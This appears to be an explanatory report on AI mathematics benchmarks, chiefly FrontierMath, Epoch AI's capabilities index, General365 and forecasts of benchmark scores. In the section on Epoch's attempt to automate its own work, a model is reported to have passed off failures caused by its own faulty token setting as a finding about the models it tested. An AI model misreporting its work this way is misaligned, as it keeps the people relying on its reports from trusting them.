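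The formula also shows how errors can make a model appear to lag in mathematics. Suppose that a model solves 90% of the sound questions on both a mathematics test and a history test, but a third of the mathematics questions are faulty. It scores 60% in mathematics and 90% in history, and the faulty questions account for the whole 30-point gap. Errors matter much less when the model is weak. With the same share of faulty questions, a model that solves 3% of the sound ones scores 2%, a loss of only one point.

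Applying this to FrontierMath gives an upper limit on how much the errors lowered scores. It assumes that no model got a point on any of the 147 problems that Epoch AI later corrected or removed. That assumption is too strict, since some of the errors may have been minor.

| Best score on the first version | Share of sound problems | Score on sound problems alone, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, Tiers 1 to 3, November 2024 | 57% | 3.5% |
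| 40.7%, Tiers 1 to 3, end of 2025 | 57% | 71% |
| 31%, Tier 4, January 2026 | 62% | 50% |

The first row shows that the 2024 lag was real, because the best models would have scored below 4% even on a test without errors. By the end of 2025, errors could have lowered scores by much more. The best score on Tiers 1 to 3 rose from 40.7% to 87% in the following six months, and as many as 30 of those 46 points could have come from repairing the test. If only a third of the problems were fatally flawed, as the May notice suggested, that maximum falls to about 20 points. On Tier 4, where the score rose from 31% to 88%, better models account for at least two-thirds of the increase.

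In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that models had solved 57% of FrontierMath's problems at least once, and its researcher Greg Burnham estimated that less than 70% were within reach of models at the time. Only 58% of the problems later turned out to be free of errors, so some problems probably seemed out of reach because of errors rather than difficulty.

### Forty people against o4-mini

A benchmark this hard has no ready-made group of human test-takers, so Epoch AI assembled one in 2025 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The group consisted of about forty people, both outstanding undergraduates and experts who had or were working towards a PhD. They formed eight teams of four or five and had 4.5 hours to solve 23 FrontierMath problems. They could search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or ask anyone outside their team for help. Seven problems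 were general, and the other sixteen needed specialist knowledge of topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics or number theory.

Epoch AI compared the teams with o4-mini, then the strongest model on FrontierMath, at its medium reasoning setting.

| Test-taker | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Average team | 19% |
| o4-mini, one attempt | 22% (5 of 23) |
| All eight teams combined | 35% (8 of 23) |

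The model beat the average team but lost to the teams combined. The average team's score measures what four or five people with a particular mix of training can do in an afternoon. It understates what experts can do, because none of the eight teams had experts in all four specialist areas, so each faced some problems that nobody on the team was equipped to solve.

The combined score counts a problem as solved if any team solved it. This draws on every team's expertise, but it also gives people eight attempts at each problem, while o4-mini had one. If each team had an independent 19% chance of solving each problem, at least one of the eight would succeed 1 − 0.81⁸ = 81% of the time. The actual figure was 35%, so the teams mostly solved the same problems, and the extra attempts helped less than they could have. o4-mini solved only problems that at least one team had solved.

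Epoch AI estimated that a fair human score on these 23 problems was between the average team's score and the combined score, at 20 to 30%. Research-level problems made up 70% of the competition, compared with 40% of the full benchmark. Adjusting for this raises the average team's score to about 30% and the combined score to 52%.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the adjustment is doubtful. Applied to o4-mini, it predicts a score of 37% on the full benchmark, but the model scored 19%. The easier problems in the competition may have been unusually easy for their tiers. If the adjustment inflates the human scores by the same factor, their range falls from 30–52% to about 15–27%, which would include o4-mini's score.

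The time limit put the human participants at a disadvantage, because people tend to keep improving when they have longer. Participants who answered a survey had spent an average of 40 minutes on their favourite problem, while o4-mini spent 5 to 20 minutes on each. The choice of problems helped the participants, since Epoch AI picked questions that needed little background or matched their expertise. No one person can know all the fields that FrontierMath covers, and Epoch AI thought it very likely that models already beat people on the complete set if breadth of knowledge counts.

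The competition also took place a year before the corrections. If errors were as common among its 23 problems as in Tiers 1 to 3 generally, about ten of them were flawed. People and the model answered the same questions, so those errors would have lowered both scores. The comparison between them is therefore more reliable than either percentage. A human baseline taken from a different test would not have this advantage.

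### When only one problem is left

The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public, so each of the 41 private problems counts for 2.4 percentage points. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra includes these results. The number of problems follows from the percentages.

| Model | Tier 4, second version | Problems solved out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 36 |
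| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 30 |

GPT-6 Astra missed one of the 41 problems, so the next model can score at most 2.4 points higher. OpenAI describes the test as saturated. Differences among the lower-scoring models are also hard to interpret. For a model that solves 88% of the problems, the typical error from the choice of questions is about 5 points, as large as the difference between the two Fable models and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5.1 and its predecessor tied, although Fable 5.1 scored 11 points higher on a test of work in a computer terminal. The two may be equally good at mathematics, or 41 problems may be too few to tell them apart.

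The tiers have also stopped working as a measure of difficulty. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the first three tiers and 88% on the fourth. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, was still below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026.

Failures near the top of the scale are also ambiguous. When a model solves 40 of 41 problems, the last one may be too hard for the model or may be another faulty question. By the same formula, a perfect mathematician would score 98% if 2% of the problems still contained fatal errors.

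### Testing models on unsolved problems

Burnham concluded in May 2026 that the usual kind of reasoning benchmark was finished. He described it as text-only, quick to work through, easy to grade and made of questions on which human experts still beat the models. He advised giving up at least one of these features. First Proof gave up easy grading by using specialist referees, and Epoch AI has mostly turned to problems that no expert has solved either.

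Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* introduced a pilot set of 14 unsolved problems in January 2026. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check, so a program can grade them without a known answer. One problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose solutions have a particular symmetry, known as the Mathieu group M₂₃. Mathematicians believe such a polynomial exists but have failed to find it. The problems' contributors guessed that the best-placed mathematician would need between a week and ten years of full-time work to have an even chance of solving one.

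GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve practice versions with known solutions, but on the real problems they tried unpromising searches or recognised the question as open and gave up. Two months later, GPT-5.4 Pro became the first model to solve one of the real problems, as Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports. Three other models then solved the same problem in Epoch AI's own tests. Its contributors had rated it "moderately interesting", the lowest of four levels. The highest, "breakthrough", is for results that would be among the year's best in all of mathematics.

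Epoch AI removes a problem once anyone solves it, because later models could look up the solution. It therefore gives no percentage scores, so the set records what AI has achieved but is poorly suited to ranking models. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that the share of problems with no solution is very likely more than 10% and probably less than 40%, so failing to solve a problem does not necessarily show a weakness in the model. Epoch AI alone owns the set, but by its full launch in July 2026, OpenAI was the only company that had bought access to the checking programs.

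Requiring a quick check also limits the mathematics that such a set can include. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, which no short program can check. They also note that Epoch AI had to withdraw two of the Open Problems in July because the checkers could miss correct solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom instead propose a set of 68 unsolved conjectures posed or popularised by Erdős, which Bloom picked from 652 open problems for interest and difficulty. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, so a false conjecture is still a fair question.

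Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, so the results include failures and costs as well as successes. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two Claude Fable models solved none.

These low scores need the same scrutiny as the 2% of 2024. The questions are less likely to be at fault, since Bloom checked the AI-written Lean statements and Lean checks the proofs. But models must also write their proofs in Lean, and a model may find a valid argument and then run out of money while translating it. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, on distances between points, its proof took 18 pages and the Lean version 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the paper could cite. Epoch AI's Open Problems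 team had avoided Lean partly for this reason, as it wanted to separate mathematical ability from skill at formalising.

In further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, Astra solved three more conjectures, for a total of five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each conjecture solved, compared with about $10,000 in the benchmark run. Astra disproved one conjecture in all six attempts, but solved two others in only one of three attempts each. The three extra solutions do not count towards its official score of 3%.

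By October 29, 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 manuscripts that month. An Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models settled the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, according to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). Later models will have the Erdős solutions in their training data, so Epoch AI can compare models only on conjectures still unsolved when that data ends. For a model trained on text up to the end of October, that leaves 51.

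## Epoch's capabilities index: mathematics and other tasks on one scale

FrontierMath shows that models have become very good at mathematics, but a mathematics test alone cannot show whether they are better at it than at other tasks. That comparison requires putting very different tests on one scale. Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on dozens of benchmarks into one number. Epoch also publishes a version that uses only mathematics benchmarks, so most leading models have both a general and a mathematics index.

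### From a score to an ability

The formula comes from item response theory. For any model and any benchmark,

predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − D))).

C is the model's ability, published as the index. D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. The slope, a, controls how quickly scores rise as ability passes the difficulty, and exp is the exponential function. When ability equals difficulty, exp(0) is 1, so the predicted score is 50%. A benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 150 gives these predictions.

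| Ability (C) | a × (C − D) | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | −2 | 12% |
| 140 | −1 | 27% |
| 150 | 0 | 50% |
| 160 | 1 | 73% |
| 170 | 2 | 88% |

The formula also works in reverse. If a model scores s on the benchmark, the ability that fits the score is

C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / a.

For a score of 27%, this gives 150 + ln(0.27/0.73)/0.1, or about 140. If the benchmark tests mathematics and the model's general index is 150, its expected score is 50%. A score of 27% therefore puts the model about 10 points below its general index in mathematics.

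The slope reflects how widely a benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them, and the slope is steep. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

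| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted score at ability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Predicted score at ability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Predicted score at ability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points of ability needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A model of ability 140 scores 14 points lower on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML, and a model of ability 150 scores 13 points higher. The gap reverses even though only a single ability has risen. Raw scores could therefore be lower in mathematics than in other tasks at first and higher later, even if models had only one ability, as long as the mathematics tests had steeper slopes.

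### How Epoch AI estimates ability and difficulty

Epoch AI estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from a large table of scores. It does not use models' release dates or the computing power used to train them. Each model's estimated ability is a range of plausible values, and the published index is the average of that range.

Epoch AI includes a model in its index only if at least four of the model's scores lie between 10% and 90%. The index's units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 as reference points.

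Real scores scatter around the predictions. Epoch AI assumes that the scatter is widest around 50% and shrinks towards the ends:

typical scatter = 2σ × √(p × (1 − p)),

where p is the predicted score and σ is the benchmark's own scatter at 50%. If σ is 5 points, a model with a predicted score of 90% will typically land about 3 points away from it.

A single number for each model predicts its benchmark scores fairly well. In the paper that introduced the method, Ho and colleagues fitted it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, or about 19% of the 6,802 possible combinations of model and benchmark. The predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25.

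The formula assumes that scores can run from 0 to 100%. Ho and colleagues point out that guessing on a four-option test scores about 25% on average, and that faulty questions can keep the best scores below 100%. Faulty questions matter particularly for mathematics because Epoch AI found so many in the first version of FrontierMath. If a third of a test's questions are faulty, two models that solve 90% and 75% of the sound ones score only 60% and 50% overall. With a slope of 0.1, the formula puts the models 11 points of ability apart based on the sound questions alone, but only 4 points apart based on their overall scores. Fitting a gentler slope to the benchmark can make up for some of this, but it also changes the estimates for weaker models.

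New, very hard benchmarks cause another problem. While all models still score close to zero, the scores give the formula little information, and Ho and colleagues think it overestimates the benchmarks' difficulty. FrontierMath was in this position through much of 2025.

The published numbers also change as Epoch AI adds results. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a general index of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 an index of 164. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.1 stood at 166 by late October 2026. The model hadn't changed, but its index had risen two points, as much as the earlier gap between the two models.

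### A separate index for mathematics

According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the mathematics index keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index but re-estimates each model's ability from its mathematics scores alone. Epoch AI chooses the ability that minimizes the squared differences between predicted and actual scores.

Suppose a model scores 27% on a mathematics test with slope 0.1 and difficulty 150, and 40% on another with slope 0.2 and difficulty 145. Taken separately, the scores correspond to abilities of 140 and 143. The single ability that best fits both scores is about 142.5. It is closer to 143 because each point of ability changes the predicted score more on the steeper test, so being a point away from 143 produces a larger error than being a point away from 140.

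A model needs at least two mathematics benchmarks to receive a mathematics index. Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty by recalculating the index on random samples of each model's scores, in which the same score can appear more than once. If a model has only two mathematics scores, half of the samples contain one of them twice and omit the other, so its index can depend heavily on a single test.

Epoch AI gives the example of a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155. It does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general index of 160, but less well on other benchmarks.

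The worked example of a 10-point shortfall depends on how other models do. It assumed that models of ability 150 usually score 50% on the test. If every model of ability 150 scored 27%, Epoch AI's fitting process would give the test a difficulty of 160 instead of 150, because

1 / (1 + exp(−0.1 × (150 − 160))) = 27%.

Each of those models would then have a mathematics index of 150, the same as its general index, so the shortfall would disappear even though they would all still fail most of the questions. The difficulties reflect how hard tasks are for AI models, not for people.

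Epoch AI says the mathematics index can't show whether models as a group are improving faster at mathematics than at other tasks, because the method scales every subject's index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. The index can show a sudden jump by one model, or a family of models moving from weak to strong in mathematics relative to its rivals.

Mathematics benchmarks also count towards the general index, so a strong mathematics score raises the general score that Epoch AI compares it with. If mathematics made up a fifth of the evidence, a 4-point lead in mathematics over the general index would correspond to a 5-point lead over the other tasks.

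### Which models lean towards mathematics

GPT-6 Astra had the highest mathematics index when Lee reported on it, at 170 compared with its general index of 166. Its software engineering index was 164, below Fable 5.1's 167. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty equal to the model's general index, a 4-point advantage over that index raises the predicted score from 50% to 60%. This difference is small compared with the gaps of 2023.

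Claude models have tended to show the opposite pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that their software index was above their general index in most generations, while their mathematics index was below it. The shortfall in mathematics may be shrinking, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had mathematics indices within 1 point of their general ones. A month after that article, Claude Fable 5 had the best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier.

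### The general component and the Claude component

The index assumes that models differ along a single dimension. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined how far that is true using principal component analysis, which finds weighted sums of the benchmark scores, called components, that account for as much of the variation between models as possible. Each component is uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

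One component accounted for about half of the variation. Every benchmark had a positive weight in it, and the weights were similar, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others. The mathematics benchmarks had weights close to those of the other tests. OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for the American contest, had a weight of 0.28 and FrontierMath's first three tiers had 0.25, compared with 0.29 for a programming test and 0.30 for the science questions of GPQA.

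A much weaker component came next. These seven benchmarks made up more than 80% of its total weight.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | office work in a simulated firm | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | operating a computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | operating a computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | building factories in a video game | +0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
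| VPCT | predicting simple physics from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | answering questions about videos | −0.35 |

Epoch AI calls this component "Claudiness". A model scores high on it if it is good at agent tasks, in which it carries out a long series of actions by itself, and comparatively poor at vision and hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.

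The Claude component is weak evidence that Claude was bad at mathematics. Epoch AI compared the components with those from random data of the same shape, and the Claude component was only borderline significant. Its weight on mathematics comes mainly from FrontierMath Tier 4, a test with 48 private problems on which the best model scored 19% at the end of 2025. One or two lucky solutions could have changed a model's result considerably.

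Many models had no scores on many of the tests, so Epoch AI filled in each missing score using the five most similar models. This tends to make models look more alike than they are, which may have inflated the estimate of the general component they share.

By September 2026 the contrast in agent tasks had faded. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2, a later test of computer use, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 72.9%, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*. OpenAI reports 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous top model.

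### One ability or many

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large general component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only improve a model by raising that ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes separate work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything, so developers work on all the abilities at once.

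Benchmark scores look much the same whether skills are trained separately or come from general training. AI history has examples of both. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played better than any human and could do nothing else. Early language models beat specialised programs at many language tasks after learning only to predict the next token in web text.

If language models have one general ability, mathematics lagged from 2020 to 2023 mostly because its tests were harder, and it would have caught up as that ability rose. If they have many separate abilities, mathematics caught up because developers trained models on millions of checkable problems, and a subject without such training can stay behind indefinitely.

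Epoch AI counts the Claude component as slight evidence that models have many separate abilities rather than one. Anthropic concentrated on programming by agents, and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. The later rise of Claude's mathematics index also supports this view. If models had a single ability, a model's mathematics index should differ from its general index only by noise, and no company's models should show a consistent gap in one direction that later disappears.

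Epoch AI regards developers' spending as stronger evidence. Developers pay heavily for specialised training data, such as practice environments for particular industries, which would be a poor investment if progress on any task carried over to all the others. Epoch AI acknowledges that companies could be buying such data even if gains spread well. The experiments on transfer are more direct evidence that gains spread only so far, since reinforcement learning on mathematics reliably improved mathematics but had mixed effects on other tasks. Those experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones.

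A cleaner test would use a benchmark that measures something unusual and that models can't have seen in training. If models have one ability, their general index should predict their scores on it, but if they have many, the index should be a poor predictor of skills that no developer has worked on. The test is hard to run, partly because only developers know what their training data contains, so outsiders can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model. It is also hard because benchmarks attract attention when the best models do badly on them, so the well-known ones are a biased sample.

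Epoch AI expects that if the many-abilities reading is right, capabilities will keep improving across the board only as long as companies can pay for each improvement separately.

### Adding people to the scale

All these comparisons are between models. By the end of August 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI had added people to the scale. This was difficult because most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and barely better than chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single score can't rank people and models correctly on both kinds of test.

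The researchers therefore gave each test-taker four abilities:

predicted score = g + (1 − g) × S(w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + w₃C₃ + w₄C₄ − D).

S is the same S-shaped curve as in Epoch AI's formula. The weights w measure how much each ability counts on a given benchmark, and g is the score that random guessing would earn. Including g addresses a flaw in the simpler formula. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, g is 0.25, and a model scores 62.5% when its weighted abilities exactly match the difficulty. Because the formula adds the weighted abilities, strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

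The researchers entered people as groups, called tiers, ranging from average adults to committees of specialists. The four abilities came from the fitting process, and the researchers then named each one after the benchmarks that depended on it most.

| Ability | Benchmarks that define it | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, tests of hazardous chemistry and biology | above every tier |
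| Agentic capabilities | long tasks, including software work and freelance projects | about level with skilled generalists |
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | above average adults, below specialists |
| Legacy question answering | older tests, mostly saturated | below people, but no recent model has taken the tests |

The researchers estimated a probability of 85% to 95% that models had passed each human tier on scientific knowledge and reasoning. The benchmarks for this ability include FrontierMath, but the estimate isn't good evidence that models beat all people at mathematics. Every model since 2023 ranks above every human tier on this ability, even those from the year when GPT-4 did no better than guessing on the AMC 10. The ability seems to consist largely of wide knowledge. Models know something about all the sciences, while few people know much about several. On GPQA's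 hardest questions, specialists scored 81% and the best model 95%, but educated people from other fields scored 22%, slightly less than guessing would give. In the chemistry test, even specialists scored only 43%, compared with 81% for the best model.

The researchers expected models to match specialists at solving abstract puzzles in spring 2027 and the best human performers by mid-2028. Models may already be ahead of this forecast. Journal du Net reports that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 95% and Fable 5.1 scored 90% on ARC-AGI-2, one of the three benchmarks that define this ability.

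The researchers fitted the four-ability model to scores for only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark, about six for the average test-taker. Without further assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. The researchers therefore required specialists to be at least as good as generalists at everything, and committees to be at least as good as their members. They also favored results in which each new model in a family was better than its predecessor. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers differently, and in those four the best models were still below average adults on abstract puzzles.

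The researchers found that four abilities predicted held-out scores far better than one. Some of that improvement probably comes from the difference between people and models, so it is weaker evidence about whether the models themselves have one ability or many.

### Everyday reasoning: General365

By 2026, several groups were reporting that models excelled at mathematics and struggled elsewhere, the reverse of the old lag. Liu, An and colleagues (2026) made this case in *General365* with puzzles that need only school-level knowledge, so that a low score can't come from missing facts. People wrote 365 original problems. Each has three variants, mostly written by language models and checked by people. The problems fall into eight overlapping categories, including rules that contradict common sense, choosing the best strategy, and trial and error.

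In the printed example, five strangers, A to E, stand in a line from youngest to oldest. Fifteen clues mention their ages, home countries, clothes and shoes, and the solver has to find the product of C's possible ages. The clues about age and position are enough to work out the ages.

1. One person is 35, which is 16 less than the combined age of the other four, so the others' ages add up to 51.
2. Two people are 12, which leaves 27 years for the remaining two.
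3. D is five years older than B. The only way to fit this with the clues about who stands where is for B to be 12 and D to be 17, which leaves 10 for the youngest.
4. The ages in order are therefore 10, 12, 12, 17 and 35.

The position clues allow two line-ups: A, B, E, D, C and A, B, C, D, E. C is 35 in one and 12 in the other, so the answer is 35 × 12 = 420. A solver who stops at the first line-up that works gets the wrong answer.

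| Model | Overall | Trial and error | Rules against common sense | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.8% | 66.8% | 55.7% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 58.6% | 65.2% | 57.2% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 54.9% | 64.9% | 49.2% | 48.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6% | 58.2% | 47.3% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning | 37.6% | 50.3% | 37.1% | 22.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of the 26 models, at 62.8%. Liu and colleagues contrast this with the near-perfect scores of leading models in mathematics and physics, and conclude that models' reasoning depends heavily on the subject.

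The contrast depends on which mathematics test is used. Gemini 3 Pro had a perfect score on the 2025 AIME, 37 points above its General365 score, but scored 19% on the first version of FrontierMath Tier 4, 44 points below its General365 score. The model finds General365 harder than a school contest and easier than research problems, which is little evidence of whether it reasons better in mathematics than elsewhere.

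Liu and colleagues also selected problems partly for being hard for AI. They discarded any that the strongest models solved easily, so low scores are partly due to the selection. A mathematics test built the same way would also produce low scores, as FrontierMath did in 2024.

The puzzles are also fairly close to mathematics. The example is a small problem in arithmetic and combinatorics, and 238 of the 365 original problems have a numerical answer that a program can check. This may be why DeepSeek-V3.2 gained as much as 17 points when it reasoned at length before answering. The gain suggests that skills trained on checkable problems carry over to puzzles of this type.

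General365 shows that models have trouble with problems that a well-educated adult could at least understand. They did worst at choosing the best of several workable strategies, where no model scored above 52%. A solver who finds one strategy that works still has to make sure that no better one exists. Liu and colleagues keep half of the questions private to detect contamination. Their public ranking contains no model from the second half of 2026, so the scores may be well out of date.

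### Epoch AI's own work as a test

Epoch AI, which publishes the index, has also tried giving its employees' work to AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first large round. According to Mantell and Stewart, six models received 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Staff graded the results by hand against a list of requirements that they would apply to a colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

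Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because the requirements they met may have been the easier ones. Every submission would have needed to be rejected or revised if a person had handed it in.

Models did better on clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing, rather than as a mistake in its own set-up. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's style but drew a chart crowded with information, while a human designer produced a simple one.

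Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre.

A model is more likely to fail every task here than on an ordinary benchmark, because a submission must meet all of a task's requirements to pass. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each, independently of the others. It passes the task only 0.82¹⁰ ≈ 14% of the time, and it would fail all of 11 such tasks about one time in five. A model can therefore meet most of the requirements and still pass no tasks.

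The choice of tasks also lowers the pass rate. Epoch AI removed a simple charting task before publishing the October results because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models can already do keeps the pass rate low even as models improve.

The November results also show that models with the same index can differ in the quality of their open-ended work. Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and GPT-6.2 Astra matched it, according to *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi's weekly newsletter. On Epoch AI's own work, Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%. GPT-6.2 Astra also did no better than GPT-6 Astra had in October, although its index was several points higher. The two rounds may differ in their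 tasks or grading, but a rise in the index doesn't guarantee a matching rise in the quality of open-ended work.

The Remote Labor Index, a test by another organisation, gives a similar result for work from many trades. It uses real freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and web design, and human judges compare each result with that of a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.5% for the best system when the test first appeared. The newer models also had better supporting software, so not all of the increase is due to the models. On the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4, Fable 5 solved 88% of the problems.

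Missing verification explains the mistakes that Hong describes in November better than a lack of knowledge does. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. In mathematics, training on checkable answers had taught models to recheck their steps and try again. A research plan or a chart has no answer key, and a model that rates its own weak draft above a stronger one is unlikely to revise it.

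## Forecasts of mathematics scores checked against results

Many people have used the gap between mathematics and other tasks to predict what AI will do next, and by late 2026 many of those predictions could be checked. Forecasters usually underestimated how fast mathematics scores would rise. They made similar mistakes about other subjects, and some of their most accurate forecasts were for mathematics.

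### What a low mathematics score might predict

Some people take a low score as a sign that current methods will never do the task well, however much developers scale them up. Hendrycks and colleagues argued this way when they estimated that a model would need 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% on MATH. When they released the dataset, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do.

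A low score can also lie at the bottom of an S-shaped curve like the one behind Epoch AI's index, so a score of 7% may only mean that the steep rise hasn't started. The best score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, had earlier risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

Others see mathematics as an early sign of what will happen in other fields. If training on checkable answers closed the gap, the same training should later bring similar gains in programming and other work that a program can grade, and much smaller gains in tasks such as essay writing.

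### The 2021 forecasts for MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had helped create MATH and MMLU, paid for forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks. He used Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accurate probabilities, and each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. The forecasters gave a probability distribution for the best score on June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025.

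| Benchmark | Score when introduced | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 43.9% | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | not given | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the model) | not given | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The forecasters expected the MATH score to rise by 5.8 percentage points, but it rose by 43.4. Percentage points are a poor unit for this comparison because the same improvement in a model moves a score much less near 0% than near 50%. The log-odds of a score p, ln(p / (1 − p)), correct for this. They also suit Epoch AI's capabilities index, in which the log-odds of a model's predicted score rise linearly with its ability.

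- 6.9% gives ln(0.069 / 0.931) = −2.60.
- 12.7% gives ln(0.127 / 0.873) = −1.93.
- 50.3% gives ln(0.503 / 0.497) = 0.01.

On mathematics, the forecasters expected a rise of 0.67 and the actual rise was 2.61, nearly four times as much. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they expected 0.53 and the actual rise was 1.00, about 1.9 times as much. Correcting the MMLU scores for guessing lowers that ratio only to 1.7, so the ratio of actual to expected rise was about twice as large for mathematics as for general knowledge.

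The forecasters' figure for June 2025, 52%, was also far too low. It surprised Steinhardt at the time because he thought it too high, but models almost reached it in ten months instead of nearly four years, and they passed 90% in 2024.

Whether the forecast was too high or too low also depended on the deadline. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model with extra training on mathematical text, and Google released the result on the day the forecasts came due. The best score before that was about 7%, so if the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

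Better forecasters would probably not have predicted Minerva's score. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which may have made the forecasts look more confident than the forecasters were. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. Minerva's 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's distribution for 2026.

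### The second year

Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023 and scored them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution, and the MMLU result, GPT-4's 86.4%, fell at the 66th. Forecasters on the public site Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but badly on MMLU, where the result was far outside the range they had thought likely.

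In July 2022, a month before Hypermind's forecasts closed, its median forecast for the 2023 MMLU score was 72.5%. That implied a rise of 0.2 on the log-odds scale from the previous year's 68%, but the actual rise was 1.1. The forecasters' error on this general-knowledge test was therefore larger, relative to what they expected, than their 2022 error on mathematics.

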